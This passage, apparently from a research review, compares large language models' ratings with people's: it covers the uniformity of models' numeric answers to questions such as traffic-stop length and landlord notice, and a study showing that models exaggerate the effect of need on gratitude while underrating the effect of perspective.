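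The models' answers were often more uniform than people's. At least half of their answers on traffic stops were exactly 15 minutes, while people typically differed from their median by three minutes. This is more striking than uniformity in repeated sampling because it covers 26 models from six companies. Patel and colleagues list a typical distance from the median for 22 questions. The models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 of these and further apart on five, including immigrant detention.

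Patel and colleagues note that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, models mostly answered 24 hours, a common legal minimum in the United States. Someone who remembers that rule will give the same answer every time, even without a strong opinion about landlords. If models answer moral questions similarly, by recalling that stealing or lying is wrong, their ratings of a small theft could be both uniform and harsh. This explanation is a guess, since the questions about amounts didn't ask how wrong anything was.

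### Ratings of gratitude

Strictness about wrongs can't explain exaggerated ratings of things that aren't wrong. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, tested 12 recent models on 24 stories about help, such as a student sharing an umbrella with a classmate. In some versions, the recipient badly needed the help, and in others didn't need it at all. The models and 48 Chinese university students used a five-point scale to rate how grateful the recipient would feel. Each model rated every text 30 times.

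People rated gratitude 1.33 points higher when the need was pressing than when the help was unneeded. For the models, the difference ranged from 1.16 to 1.83 points and was reliably larger than people's for 10 of the 12. The models' differences were 0.87 to 1.38 times the human one, a range that includes the earlier rough estimate of 1.2 for the stretch in GPT-5's moral ratings.

Chen and colleagues compared ratings in raw scale points, so the models' low variation doesn't explain the exaggeration. They also cite a result in which three models repeated 156 scenario experiments from management and psychology and produced consistently larger effects than people did, but low variation may have inflated those effects.

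Another possible explanation is that the students grew tired or careless, since they read 96 texts in one sitting. This would have made their ratings differ less between versions than they should have. The models saw each text separately.

The models' gratitude ratings don't fit a general stretch of the scale, which should enlarge every difference. The half of the students who imagined being the recipient rated gratitude 0.76 points higher than the half who imagined being the helper. The models' difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.73 points and was reliably smaller than the students' for 11 of the 12 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest contrast for need, 1.38 times the human one. Stretching the students' gratitude ratings by that factor would give a difference of 1.04 points, but the model's was about 0.24.

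Telling the models to answer as a Chinese university student raised the difference between recipients and helpers by only 0.10 points on average, against an average shortfall of 0.44. The models apparently exaggerated a feature that the story states outright, that someone badly needs help, and underrated one that depends on whose position the reader takes. Moral vignettes usually state the offence outright and leave out most of what might excuse it, such as a bad day or an old quarrel. If models respond the same way to these vignettes, they could rate a rude remark more harshly than people do, even if their standard for rudeness is no stricter. Adding an explicit excuse to some vignettes would test this.

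Models don't exaggerate all ratings. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, models playing survey respondents avoided the endpoints of the scale, so any habit of choosing extreme numbers would have to depend on what the question asks.
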